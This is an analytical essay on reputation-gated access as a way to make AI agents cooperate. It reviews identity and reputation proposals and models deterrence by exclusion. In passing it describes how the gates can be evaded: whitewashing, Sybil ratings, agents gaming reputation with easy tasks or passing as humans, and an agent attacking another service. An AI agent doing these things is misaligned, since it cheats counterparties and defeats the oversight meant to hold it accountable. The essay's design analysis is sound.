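# Reputation-gated network access as a way to make AI agents cooperate

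## What reputation-gated access means

Reputation-gated network access lets an AI agent connect to a service, log in, buy or sell only while its record of past conduct is good. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as calling online services, sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and that others can hold to account for it. A gate is appealing because it works from outside the agent. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that whoever designs a platform where agents meet may have little control over what those agents are trying to achieve. The gate is meant to make them behave well anyway, because they would lose access if they misbehaved.

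Suppose a shipping company's agent wants to buy a month of data on port delays for two dollars. It has never dealt with the seller's agent or heard of its operator. The buyer's agent could take the file and not pay. Two dollars is too little to sue over, and the two agents may never meet again. But if the seller reports the nonpayment and other data sellers act on the report, the buyer's agent will lose access to their data too.

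The payment side of this example already exists. In May 2025, Coinbase introduced x402, a system that lets software pay for a web resource as part of requesting it. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 130 million x402 transactions by May 2026, although monthly volume peaked in late 2025 and has fallen since. Buyers also have an opportunity to cheat, because a seller checks a payment before the money moves, and some sellers hand over the goods in between. Ling and colleagues found flaws in official software kits and in a live deployment that let a buyer obtain resources without paying properly, and reported them to the vendors.

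### The dilemma inside the trade

Game theorists call a situation of this shape a prisoner's dilemma. Each side chooses between cooperation, the action that benefits everyone in the interaction although another action would pay the actor more at once, and defection, the action that pays the actor more at once at the others' expense. The seller has a temptation of its own, since it could send a worthless file. With the payoffs that textbooks usually give, the trade looks like this:

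| | Seller sends real data | Seller sends junk |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3 each | buyer 0, seller 5 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | buyer 5, seller 0 | 1 each |

If the seller sends real data, the buyer gets 5 by not paying and 3 by paying. If the seller sends junk, the buyer gets 1 by not paying and 0 by paying. Not paying is better for the buyer in both cases, and by the same reasoning, sending junk is better for the seller. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The argument depends only on the ranking of the payoffs. More intelligence does not help, because the reasoning is correct for a single meeting between strangers who care only about their own payoff.

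A later meeting can change the answer. When the same two agents trade repeatedly, each can punish the other directly. Strangers lack that option, so a gate relies on indirect reciprocity, which is cooperation that lasts because third parties treat an actor according to how it treated others. If the buyer defects on a cooperative seller, it gains two points today but loses the trades that other sellers will refuse it. Whether that loss outweighs the two points depends on how many trades it loses and how much weight it gives to the future.

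That calculation does not require benevolence, which means caring about others' welfare for its own sake rather than behaving well out of self-interest. Tewolde calls mechanisms of this kind "morality-agnostic" for that reason. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Trust* (2023), draws a related distinction between trusting a friend's intentions and trusting a stranger's behaviour. We can be confident that someone won't steal without knowing whether they want to. He lists four things that produce trust (morals, reputation, laws and security technology) and groups reputation with morals as personal and informal. A reputation gate turns reputation into a kind of security technology, much as Uber's star ratings do in Schneier's example of strangers who can safely share a car. Somebody still has to report honestly and run the gate fairly, and whether those people need to be benevolent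 is a separate question.

### From an act to a refusal

Six things have to happen before an unpaid file leads to denied access. Someone observes the act, attributes it to an identity, judges it, records the judgement and shares the record, and then a gatekeeper uses the record to decide on access. The gatekeeper is whoever sets or applies the gate, such as a service, a registry, a payment provider or a court. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000), an early and still useful account of eBay and its contemporaries, gives a shorter list of requirements: entities that last, feedback that someone captures and passes on, and people who use the feedback to decide whom to trust. The longer list is useful because each step can fail while the others work.

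The seller in the example sees at once that no money came, but a buyer who receives subtly false data may not find out for months. If the seller stole the data, both parties may be content with the sale. Misconduct that no counterparty notices or minds never enters the chain. People also keep quiet about much of what they do notice. Resnick and colleagues observed that eBay users had little reason to fill in a form after a sale and some reason to fear a retaliatory rating, so they reported only really bad performance. Software can log some things, such as whether a payment arrived or how long a reply took, without waiting for a complaint.

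Next, the complaint must be tied to an identity. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, note that the access tokens online services issue today work for one service at a time. These tokens cannot link an agent's activity across counterparties or link an agent to the sub-agents it creates. Where attribution is weak, an operator can drop an identity with a bad record and return under a new one (whitewashing). It can also run many identities at once to gain influence or inflate ratings (a Sybil attack).

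A reputation system also has to define what an agent's name covers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should bind together its operator, service address, model or software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. If an operator replaces the model but keeps the name, the old record describes a system no longer in use. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public blockchain registries of agents and their ratings, makes each identity a transferable token, so one operator can also transfer a well-rated name to another.

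The ERC-8004 records look worst on judgement. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on every identity and feedback event on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Raters attach free-form labels to their scores, so one number may measure uptime and another the rate of successful tasks, and the feedback rarely points to an interaction that anyone could verify. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was about five and a half cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two chains. Between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the chain, showed signs of coordinated Sybil behaviour. When ratings don't reflect conduct, the threat of losing access gives little reason to pay debts, either to an agent that can buy good ratings for a few cents or to one that expects bad ratings whatever it does.

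A reputation record can lose information even when each judgement in it was sound. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, separate the level of a reputation, meaning how favourable the ratings are, from its maturity, meaning how much evidence supports them. If the record keeps only the average, a perfect score after three sales looks the same as one after three thousand. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and a gatekeeper who sees only an average cannot detect this.

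If nobody shares the record, the cheated seller will refuse the buyer next time, but every other seller will still serve it. The obstacle to sharing is often commercial rather than technical. Amazon at first let users import their eBay ratings, but dropped the service after eBay protested that the ratings were its property, according to Resnick and colleagues. Privacy protections can also prevent sharing. The digital identity *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes an identifier that an identity provider generates for use at only one service. Using a different identifier at each service protects the user from tracking, but it would also keep two services from finding out that they had dealt with the same cheat.

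Finally, someone has to act on the record. *AgentReputation* (2026), a framework for agents that write and review software, keeps separate reputation records for separate contexts and uses a separate policy engine to turn them into decisions. If no rule links the record to decisions, or a gatekeeper overrides the rule for lucrative customers, defecting has no consequences for the agent, even when the record is accurate.

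These failures compound. In a hypothetical case where each of the six steps worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 53 percent of defections would end in a refusal. Evidence that one component works, such as a tamper-proof ledger, is therefore weak evidence that the whole gate works.

### Identity is not conduct

Discussions of agent access often confuse authentication, authorisation, reputation and exclusion. Authentication establishes who is requesting access. In NIST's definition, a claimant proves control of the credentials attached to an account. Authorisation establishes what the requester may do, and software usually decides whether to grant access by evaluating the requester's attributes. Reputation is information about an identity's past conduct that others use to decide how to treat it. Exclusion is the temporary or permanent refusal of access or trade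 as a penalty, and the agent loses the value of the dealings it would otherwise have had. A reputation gate is an authorisation rule that counts past conduct among the requester's attributes, requires authentication to find the right record, and uses exclusion as its penalty.

In practice, a participant can easily have a verified identity without a good reputation, or the reverse. A swindler with a valid passport passes authentication every time, while someone can trade honestly for ten years under a pseudonym that nobody has ever matched to a person. Xiong and colleagues note that the certificates behind secure websites authenticate domains, "not conduct", and that decentralised identifiers have the same gap. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this to the difference between knowing who is knocking and knowing whether to open the door. Yet *Evolution of Market Microstructure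 in the Age of AI* (2026), which sorts agent protocols by the question each one addresses, gives ERC-8004 a single row for both whether an agent is who it claims to be and whether it has behaved well. On the evidence above, the registry is a poor guide to whether an agent has behaved well.

Identity does allow some penalties that a score alone does not. Chan and colleagues use the term identity binding for linking an agent or its actions to a legal identity, such as a person or a company, and compare it to a licence plate. An intermediary could keep the link private and release it after harm occurs, so that the injured party has someone to sue. A badge of good character, however, can mislead. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

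Official work on agent identity has so far mostly left out reputation. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for comment on identification, authentication, authorisation and auditing under separate headings, but include no heading for reputation. The draft concentrates on agents inside an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources, such as the stranger's agent with the port data, out of the initial effort.

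### How hard the gate closes

The weakest gate is a visible score that others may ignore. Chan and colleagues suggest warnings about agents that lack certain safeguards, like the warnings browsers show for insecure websites. Those who see a bad score decide whether to penalize the agent, and a seller who badly needs customers may serve it anyway.

A stronger gate sets a limit that varies with the score. A new buyer might have to pay in advance, while one with a long record gets the data before paying. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes something close to this, in which each party that hands out work keeps its own private threshold of trust, higher for tasks with more at stake, and adjusts an agent's autonomy and supervision accordingly. Because every improvement in the record brings a little more access, the agent has something to gain or lose at each level and can regain access after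 a lapse. The limit has to cap the possible loss, though, because a score alone does not. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising agents' payments, warns that a buyer who converts a global score directly into a payment decision may put an arbitrarily large sum at risk. The same paper reports that in ERC-8004, one top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent over a threshold of 90.

The strongest gate is outright refusal, in which the gatekeeper puts the identity on a blocklist or admits only identities on an approved list. The harm to the agent depends on how many gatekeepers refuse it together. One data seller's refusal is an inconvenience if fifty others sell the same file, but a refusal by the payment provider may end the agent's business. Refusal also makes mistakes hard to undo, because an agent that nobody will deal with cannot earn a better record. Once an agent is permanently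 excluded, it has nothing more to lose under that name and more reason to take a new one.

### What the evidence has to settle

If reports of fraud fall by half after a marketplace adopts a gate, agents may have started to pay their debts. Or the gate may have removed the cheats without changing how anyone else behaves, which still benefits the remaining traders. But the cheats may also have returned under clean names, or moved to frauds that counterparties do not notice. The evidence therefore needs to show when the threat of losing access changes what agents do, and when it changes only the names they use or how their records look.

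Much of the technical literature on trust has a narrower aim. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) states that its trust model is meant to distinguish good agents from bad ones, "not directly to cause agents to behave in a good manner". Some models cannot be used to show whether agents would change their conduct. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) simulates a data market much like the one in the example, and usefully switches the sharing of fraud records, identity verification and advance checking of the data on and off separately. But each seller in the simulation has a fixed type, and a fraudulent seller always sells fraudulent data, so any gain for buyers must come from avoiding fraudulent sellers or checking their data, not from deterrence.

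Other kinds of evidence get closer, but each has limits. Design documents describe what a gate would do if every step worked. Game theory and economic models show when an agent that calculates correctly would benefit from good conduct, even if it can change its name. Experiments with people and with language models can compare the same participants with and without the gate. This is the cleanest test of whether conduct changes, but the stakes are usually small and the periods short. Marketplaces and networks that already use reputation have years of records of real payments and refusals. However, an operator who left under one name and returned under another can look in those records like one expelled bad actor and one honest newcomer.

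## The proposals and how their gates would work

The design documents differ on whether a reputation record should follow the AI or the people behind it. They differ less on how to refuse access, which is the easiest part to specify. It is harder to specify who decides that an agent has misbehaved and how that agent can regain access.

### An address for every AI

David Brin, a science fiction writer trained as a physicist, proposed in his 2023 WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that people and institutions refuse to do business with any advanced AI that can't prove which one it is. He argues from human history that only rivals with a reason to expose each other have ever restrained powerful people. He expects that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, so he wants them to watch each other. They have to be separate individuals to do this, because if a program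 runs as countless copies or merges with its peers, no particular AI can be accused.

Each advanced AI would therefore have a registered name and a "Soul Kernel", a part of the program that stays in one specific piece of computer memory while the rest could run anywhere. The kernel would work like a driver's licence, which a customer or a rival AI could check to confirm that a particular registered AI is doing the work. Brin wants the kernel tied to hardware because he expects future AIs to forge any identifier made only of code, and he doubts that blockchains would stay secure against them. An AI below some level of ability would need a higher-ranked one to vouch for it.

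In Brin's proposal, rival AIs would denounce misconduct in return for rewards such as memory and processing power. Some form of due process would follow, but he declines to design the courts. An AI could lose its kernel if a court rules against it or the owner of its host computer disowns it. It could then look for another host that the public trusts, or offer a revised version of itself that seems better. Otherwise it would become an outlaw. Brin prefers letting customers refuse to deal with an AI to regulating it, because customers can act much faster than a parliament can pass a law.

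Under this scheme, customers check an AI's name. Its conduct affects its access only if somebody takes its kernel away, so an AI that cheats without losing a case keeps full access. An AI could also lose its standing without having cheated, if its host wanted the machine back. When a disgraced AI returns as a revised version, customers have to work out for themselves whether anything but the name has changed. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023), a blog post that accompanied the essay, adds a reward for AIs that grow more capable while acting benevolently, which is that they may reproduce by splitting into smaller entities that can still compete fairly. Brin admits that this part could be tricky. Somebody would have to distinguish benevolence from good behaviour under observation.

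### A login that follows the owners

*httpi*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attaches the record to people instead. The web's secure protocol, https, already makes servers prove their identity. Under httpi, clients would have to prove theirs too, through one identity layer that all services share, so that a ban at one service would count at the others. The system recognises only humans and businesses, and it treats a business as a weighted list of its shareholders. An AI has no identity of its own, so its requests carry the identity of the person whose computer it runs on or the company whose server it runs on.

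Every human would get a free global rate limit, which caps how many requests they can make across all services in a given time. A business would have to pay a deposit to get one. Anyone could raise their limit by depositing more. Both parties to an interaction would sign their messages and keep logs for a few days.

In the earlier example, the buyer's agent collects the file of port delays and does not pay. The seller sends its signed logs to an automatic court, and the buyer gets time to answer with its own. Several independent AIs examine the logs and both parties' reputations, and each bets money on what a human judge would decide. Usually the answer they consider most likely becomes the verdict. Human judges instead decide a random share of cases, with a larger share for more serious ones, and the AIs that bet wrongly on those cases lose money. The author credits the idea to Vitalik Buterin,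 a founder of the Ethereum blockchain.

How well the court resists bribery depends on that random check. Suppose human judges take up 2 percent of small disputes, bets settle only when they do, and each AI has 100 dollars at stake. An AI that knowingly backs the wrong side then expects to lose two dollars, so a three-dollar bribe would more than cover it. Larger stakes or more frequent human review would raise the cost of bribery, but also the cost of the court, and the dispute is over a two-dollar file. The logs would be enough to settle the case of the unpaid file, but if the seller had invented the port delays and the buyer found out two months later, neither side would still be required to keep the evidence.

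The court can lower a party's rate limit or take its deposit. The penalty also reaches the humans behind a business and the other businesses they own, so an owner can't escape it by founding a new company. If the logs show a real crime, the system reveals the identities and the case falls under national law. The proposal sets no date on which a penalty lapses, and the only way it gives to raise a limit is a bigger deposit. If punished owners may also do this, a rich operator can pay to have its limit restored.

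The post gives one example of divided blame. A user gives a harmless instruction to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the agent makes the user's computer attack another service. That service takes the user to court because the requests carried the user's identity. The user submits logs of the original instruction, and the court fines Claude or lowers its limit instead. The case becomes public, and some users stop using Claude. This is the post's most plausible account of how a penalty could improve conduct, because the loss falls on the developer, who can change the model.

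Elsewhere the author responds to the objection that a badly trained AI doesn't care about fines by arguing that it doesn't need to, because a fine leaves it with less money and therefore less compute. That would limit the damage without deterring the agent, which would behave just as badly if somebody restored its access.

A commenter objected that the author had skipped all the difficult parts, namely "free and reliable identity", "free and perfect adjudication" and punishment without side effects. The commenter asked which human, agency or AI would check the identities, judge the cases and enforce the verdicts. The commenter also rejected the analogy with human society, which punishes only a tiny fraction of misbehaviour, and argued that the world has been safe from humans mainly because they generally lack the power to destroy it.

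The author answered that the pieces already exist. Some internet services require zkPassport, which lets people prove facts about themselves without revealing who they are, and Kleros and other projects are building courts like those described. The system doesn't depend on clients wanting to identify themselves, because those that refuse can't interact at all. As for power, the more damage an entity could do, the more of its interactions should require identification and logs.

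The author answers the charge of science fiction better than the objection itself. The example given of zkPassport in use is a cryptocurrency project's token sale, which is much more limited than a login behind every request on the internet. The author concedes that people will sell their identities or have them stolen, and proposes keeping the free limit low and giving a small reward to anyone who proves that they hold somebody else's private key. The author does not address side effects, where the design is most vulnerable. Because penalties pass through shareholdings, a verdict against one company's agent could slow down the agents of a small investor who had no say in the matter, along with every other business that investor owns. A limit of zero also isolates an owner completely only if everyone uses httpi, so it is unclear whether partial adoption is enough.

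### A badge at every gateway

*The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026), a proposed protocol for commerce between machines, describes the refusal itself in the most detail. Each running instance of an agent carries a badge signed by its parent organisation and sends it when connecting to a service. The badge names the instance, its owner, its parent organisation and a compliance certificate, and is valid for a limited time, just under six hours in Howlett's example. Every participating gateway must check the badge against a public registry before it accepts a connection, ideally within half a second.

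Organisations sit below state and national authorities in a hierarchy, and each level can add restrictions but cannot relax those from above. When an agent defies an order, the governing authority posts a signed revocation to the registry, and the gateways then cut the agent's open sessions and reject new ones. The agent holds a spending token with a limit (ten dollars in the example) instead of its owner's payment details. Revoking the badge also freezes this token, so the agent can no longer buy computing power, data or any other metered service from participants. Howlett calls the result a silo. The agent can keep running on the machines it already has, and nobody tries to track it down.

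Enforcement would take seconds, but Howlett leaves the judging to existing governments and courts. The draft lists two open questions: who should hold a legislature's keys, and whether a court should act through one key or a majority of its judges' keys. The badge has no field for a customer's rating. A seller with an unpaid two-dollar invoice would have to persuade an authority to revoke the buyer's badge.

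The badge is therefore a record of compliance, not a graded reputation. Howlett does define levels, but they are based on the operator's equipment. Level 2 requires the full set of cryptographic, logging and emergency-stop features, and level 3 adds requirements such as continuous key changes and live external audits. An agent that has sent junk to a thousand buyers can hold the same badge as an honest one until an authority acts, and then it loses the badge entirely.

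How an agent regains access depends on the order that stopped it. An authority can suspend an instance and later let it resume, and the operator may restart an instance after an ordinary termination. After a revocation, the parent organisation could sign a badge for a new instance the same day, because it issues the badges itself and they contain no history. To prevent that, the authority would have to revoke the organisation's own signing key or order a complete halt, which blocks new instances until the same or a higher authority lifts it. Either step would also stop the organisation's honest agents.

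The document has no official status as a standard. Howlett, who lists no affiliation, submitted it on 8 June 2026 as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It expires on 10 December. Anyone may submit such a draft. In its notice on another one, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, the IETF disclaims any endorsement and gives the draft "no formal standing" in the standards process.

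### Registries that refuse nobody

ERC-8004 provides information for a gate, but others have to build the gate. The first version, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), set out registries for identity, reputation and validation, and kept everything application-specific off the blockchain. A later text on Ethereum's standards site keeps the three registries and specifies them in more detail.

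In the identity registry, each agent has a transferable token that points to a file listing the agent's name, its service addresses and the kinds of trust it supports. In the reputation registry, clients post scores with optional labels and a link to further evidence. The scores run from 0 to 100 in that text, while Ethernal, a vendor's blog, describes a later revision that accepts signed values with a chosen number of decimal places. A client can revoke its rating, and anyone can attach a response, such as proof of a refund. In the validation registry, an agent can ask a third-party validator to rerun a job with money at stake, verify a cryptographic proof or rely on secure hardware, and the validator posts a result.

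In the version with scores from 0 to 100, an agent must sign an authorisation before a client can rate it. A seller that planned to cheat could withhold the signature from its victim, so a careful buyer would ask for it before paying. According to the text, the rule is only a partial defence against Sybil attacks, because an operator can still authorise its own fake clients.

The registries do not themselves refuse agents with low scores. The designers want identifiers that resist censorship, and they leave penalties for dishonest validators to other systems. Datawallet's *ERC-8004 Explained*, a guide for cryptocurrency users, gives examples of how services might use the records. A marketplace could rank agents by speed, an insurer could rank them by disputes, and a fund could require strong feedback and recent validation before letting an agent move large sums. One service may accept an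 agent that another refuses, so an agent with a poor record can look for a more lenient service, earn better ratings or register a new token. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed add-on, would limit the use of new registrations to escape a poor record. It would link an agent's registrations on different blockchains, which ERC-8004 does not do, and keep any record of slashing (the forfeiture of a deposit for misconduct) attached to the agent even after its owner removes a link.

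Payment is handled separately, through x402. A server answers an unpaid request with the web's "payment required" code and a price, and the client repeats the request with a signed payment. An ERC-8004 rating can include proof of such a payment, which shows that the rater's account sent money to the agent's account, but not that the accounts belong to different people. An operator that pays itself loses only the fees.

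Escrow protects a trade even when neither side has a reputation. In *ERC-8183*, a draft standard (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a client locks the payment in a contract and names an evaluator. The provider then submits a reference to the finished work. The contract pays the provider if the evaluator approves the work and refunds the client if the evaluator rejects it. The client can also reclaim the money if the deadline passes without a decision.

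Escrow prevents the buyer of the port data from simply taking the file and not paying. But the draft allows the client, here the buyer, to be its own evaluator, so the buyer could receive the data, reject it and collect the refund. The seller also goes unpaid if an outside evaluator never answers. Because the seller now depends on the evaluator's honesty and diligence, the evaluator's reputation matters instead of the buyer's.

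ERC-8183 also has an optional feature close to a gate. A client may attach a hook, a small program that can block particular steps of the job. Crapis and colleagues suggest a hook that stops the client from assigning a provider whose ERC-8004 reputation is below a threshold, or that requires extra safeguards for such a provider. The client chooses the hook, and a contract that doesn't support hooks still complies with the standard. A client that names its provider when it creates the job skips the assignment step, so the check would have to run when the client funds the job. Crapis and colleagues also recommend feeding the outcome back into ERC-8004. A completed job would count in the provider's favour, while a rejection would count against it or not at all, depending on the reason and on who rejected the work.

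### Access in proportion to evidence

*AgentReputation* describes a gate that can grant partial access. Its policy engine sets which jobs an agent may take, how much data and how many tools it may use, and how closely its work is checked. In the paper's example, a client wants a security audit of a contract that handles 10 million dollars. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 percent success rate, but only ten security tasks, which were checked only by automated scanners. The other has done far less debugging but has completed 30 security audits, with an 85 percent success rate under expert review. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent. The policy engine does not count the debugging, so it favours the second agent and either rejects the first or requires a larger deposit from it.

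Verifiers judge the work, and the record shows each result, how it was checked and how strong the check was. An agent that performs poorly can forfeit its deposit and face stricter checks on later jobs. This penalty does not distinguish dishonesty from honest failure, so a scrupulous agent might avoid difficult work. Agents have a clearer way to rebuild their reputation than in the other designs. The first candidate, for example, could build a relevant record by taking a lower-stakes security job and doing it well under expert review. New agents might start with higher deposits, demonstrations or tasks in a closed test environment, though the paper leaves the right balance open. Collusion between agents and verifiers is also unresolved, though the paper suggests assigning verifiers at random. The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no tests.

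Chan and colleagues propose components that others could use to build a gate. They would give an ID to each agent instance (one running copy with its own user, tools and memory), because two instances of the same model can behave differently and deserve different treatment. The ID could carry certificates about the tools the instance can use, how much autonomy it has or how it handles sensitive information. If others preferred to deal with certified agents, developers would have a reason to build agents that qualify. But certificates can go out of date, and Chan and colleagues don't settle when to revoke them. They also leave open whether agent IDs need a reviewing system, so reputation is only a possible addition to their scheme.

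Chan and colleagues also propose agent channels, which are separate entrances to a service for agents. The provider could close the agent channel during an incident while people go on using the ordinary entrance. But an agent that can pass for a person can use the ordinary entrance too, a weakness that most of these gates share. Chan and colleagues note that the usual tests for telling people from software tend to be unreliable, and they suggest making the agent channel more attractive, for instance with looser rate limits. An agent that loses access to the channel would then lose only its advantage over the ordinary entrance, which may be a small penalty.

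### What existed by late 2026

By late 2026, the systems already in use mostly handled identity, permission and payment. Datawallet lists ERC-8004 as live on Ethereum's main network, and x402 was already handling payments. Neither requires anyone to reject an agent with a bad record.

On the ordinary web, the most advanced standards work concerned the identity of automated clients. The charter of the IETF's Web Bot Auth group, in *WG Action*, gives several reasons why a bot might prove which company or product it belongs to. Websites want to control access and offer different levels of service, and both sides want protection from impersonators. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that a bot sign its requests with a cryptographic key and publish the matching key where websites can find it. The IETF group adopted this as a working draft on 1 September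 2026, so unlike the Covenant it is part of the standards process. A website could use the signatures to keep a more reliable blocklist, but it would still need another source of information about the sender's past conduct.

At IETF 127 in San Francisco, participants were still discussing whether an agent's identifier names a piece of software or one running instance of it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the discussion, which took place in a joint session of the working groups on OAuth and on identities for running software. OAuth is a widely used system for giving software limited access to an account. The answer would determine whether a reputation gate records an offence against the software or against the instance.

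The meeting also included an exploratory session on tracing what agents do across services. Any shared record of conduct would need such tracing. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) had proposed a session on this in May. The IETF declined the request in July, but the topic was later added to the San Francisco programme. NIST's draft on agent identity, discussed earlier, also does not cover reputation.

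Privacy concerns may slow this work. Flanagan worries that the information exchanged to establish trust in an agent will let services connect a person's activities across different parts of life. An agent's instructions can reveal more than browsing does. She contrasts visiting airline websites with asking an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. A shared reputation requires some of this linking. httpi would use cryptographic proofs to let a person show a valid rate limit without giving a name. But its courts would reveal identities after a serious crime, so the system must keep some way to connect the person to the record.

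The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Who is identified | Who judges | What is lost | How one returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin | The AI, through a kernel in specific hardware | Rival AIs accuse; courts left undefined | The kernel, and business with those who require one | A new trusted host or a revised version |
| *httpi* | The human or business behind the AI | AIs that bet on a human judge's verdict | Rate limit or deposit, with penalties for owners | A larger deposit; no time limit on penalties |
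| Howlett | The instance, its owner and its organisation | The authority above it | All connections and payments within the network | A resume order or restart; possibly a new badge |
| ERC-8004 | The agent, through a transferable token | Clients and validators | Whatever each service decides | Better ratings, a more lenient service or a new token |
| ERC-8183 | The accounts of client, provider and evaluator | The evaluator of each job | Payment for that job; future jobs if a hook checks reputation | A new job, subject to the client's hook |
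| *AgentReputation* | The agent, with a record for each kind of work | Verifiers; a policy engine sets access | Deposit, access and lighter checking | Lower-stakes work under strict review |
| Chan and colleagues | The instance, with an optional link to a legal identity | Certifiers and individual services | Certificates or use of the agent channel | Left open |

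## When the threat of exclusion makes cooperation pay

The proposed gates take different things from an agent that misbehaves, but all are meant to deter misbehavior through the threat of that loss. Whether the threat works depends on how much the agent gains by cheating, how likely it is to get caught, and what its access is worth. To isolate these quantities, we assume that identities are permanent, so an excluded agent cannot return under a new name, and that the agent cares only about its own payoff and calculates correctly.

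### What one defection costs

In the port-data trade, the buyer's agent earns R = 3 by paying an honest seller and T = 5 by taking the file without paying. The agent weights the next round's payoff relative to this round's by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1. Its continuation value V is the total discounted payoff it expects if it keeps its present standing. W is what it expects after exclusion, and p is the chance that a defection leads to exclusion.

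If the agent pays, it gets R now and keeps its standing, which is worth R + dV in total. If it cheats, it gets T now, keeps its standing with probability 1 − p and loses it with probability p. That is worth T + d[(1 − p)V + pW]. Paying is at least as good when

d × p × (V − W) ≥ T − R.

The left side is the expected loss from exclusion, and the right side is the immediate gain from cheating. An agent that cheats and gets away with it faces the same choice again, so if cheating once isn't worthwhile, cheating repeatedly isn't either.

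An agent that earns 3 in every round has V = 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d). If exclusion leaves it with nothing, W = 0 and the condition simplifies to d ≥ 2/(2 + 3p). When every defection leads to exclusion, d must be at least 0.4, so even a rather impatient agent will cooperate. When only one defection in ten leads to exclusion, d must be at least about 0.87.

If each of the six steps from a defection to a refusal works 68 percent of the time, independently of the others, p is about 0.1, so one in ten is not an especially pessimistic figure.

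The discount factor also covers the chance that there will be no next round. If an operator has a one-in-ten chance of retiring its agent after each trade, the agent's d is 0.9 even if nobody is impatient. By contrast, an agent that trades once a day for an operator who values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's has a d of about 0.9997. Its standing is worth more than 10,000 points, and catching one defection in 5,000 would deter it. The threat works best on agents that trade often and have a long future, and worst on an agent set up for a single errand. It has no effect on a trade that the agent knows is its last.

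The same condition limits how much a partner can safely entrust to the agent. With d = 0.9 and p = 0.1, V is 30 and the expected loss from permanent exclusion is 0.9 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.7 points, which outweighs a gain of 2 points from cheating. But if an unusually large order let the agent gain 3 points by cheating, it would do better to cheat, however long it had behaved well. A gate that raises an agent's credit limit as its record improves therefore has to keep the limit low enough that the gain from cheating stays below the expected loss from exclusion.

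A temporary ban can be enough to make cooperation pay. If a ban lasts n rounds and the agent then regains its full standing, W is dⁿV and the agent loses only V(1 − dⁿ). With d = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the ban has to last at least 13 rounds. If every defection led to a ban, one round would be enough, because the agent would lose 2.7 points to gain 2.

### Whether majority adoption is enough

Howlett claims that the Covenant doesn't need everyone to join. As long as most gateways, payment processors, computing providers and data vendors check badges, an agent whose badge has been revoked is automatically shut out of the economy those services form. This is close to true by definition, but being shut out of that part of the economy may not deter anybody. The exclusion condition can be used to determine whether it does.

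Suppose the partners who account for a share s of the agent's trade enforce a permanent ban, and the rest keep trading as before. Exclusion then leaves the agent with W = (1 − s)V, so it loses sV. With d = 0.9, the condition becomes 27 × p × s ≥ 2. To meet it, the ban must cover about 7 percent of the agent's trade if every defection leads to a ban, and about 74 percent if only one in ten does. If the ban covers just over half of the agent's trade, at least 15 percent of defections must lead to a ban.

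| Chance that a defection leads to a ban | Lowest discount factor for a permanent ban to deter | Shortest ban that deters at d = 0.9 | Share of trade that must enforce a permanent ban at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 1 round | 7% |
| 53% | 0.56 | 2 rounds | 14% |
| 10% | 0.87 | 13 rounds | 74% |
| 5% | 0.93 | None is long enough | Full adoption is not enough |

The 53 percent row assumes that each of the six steps in the chain works 90 percent of the time. If the chain's success rate drops from 53 to 10 percent, the necessary adoption rises fivefold, so a designer who cannot recruit more gatekeepers might do better to improve detection.

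These figures assume that the agent cannot replace the trade it loses. If sellers outside the scheme offer the same file at the same price, a banned buyer can move to them and lose nothing, even when most sellers enforce the ban. The figures also assume that a banned agent treats its remaining partners honestly, even though it has no reputation left to protect. If those partners ignored the record and the agent could cheat them in every round, the necessary share would rise to 84 percent with p = 0.1 and 44 percent with p = 1. A single payment provider that everyone depends on could make a small number of participants sufficient. Howlett compares the Covenant to the clearing networks that banks use, where an institution without a charter has few alternatives. The comparison holds for an agent buying data only if the agent has no other way to pay.

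### What an agent's partners need to know

The calculation assumes that other traders learn about a defection. But one of the two main results in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) is that a community whose members keep changing partners can sometimes sustain cooperation even if each member knows only what has happened to it personally. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this literature, explains the strategy, which game theorists call contagion. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defection defects against everyone from then on. Defection therefore spreads through the community and eventually reaches the cheat's own future partners.

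Contagion requires no identities or records, but the breakdown takes time to reach the agent that cheated. The number of agents affected can at most double each round, so reaching a million agents takes about twenty rounds. With the payoffs used here and d = 0.9, an agent that cheats throughout those rounds collects more than 40 points, while one that cooperates forever gets 30. Contagion also punishes agents that never cheated. Wolitzky reports that even a tiny share of agents that always defect makes cooperation collapse in a large anonymous population, whatever the discount factor.

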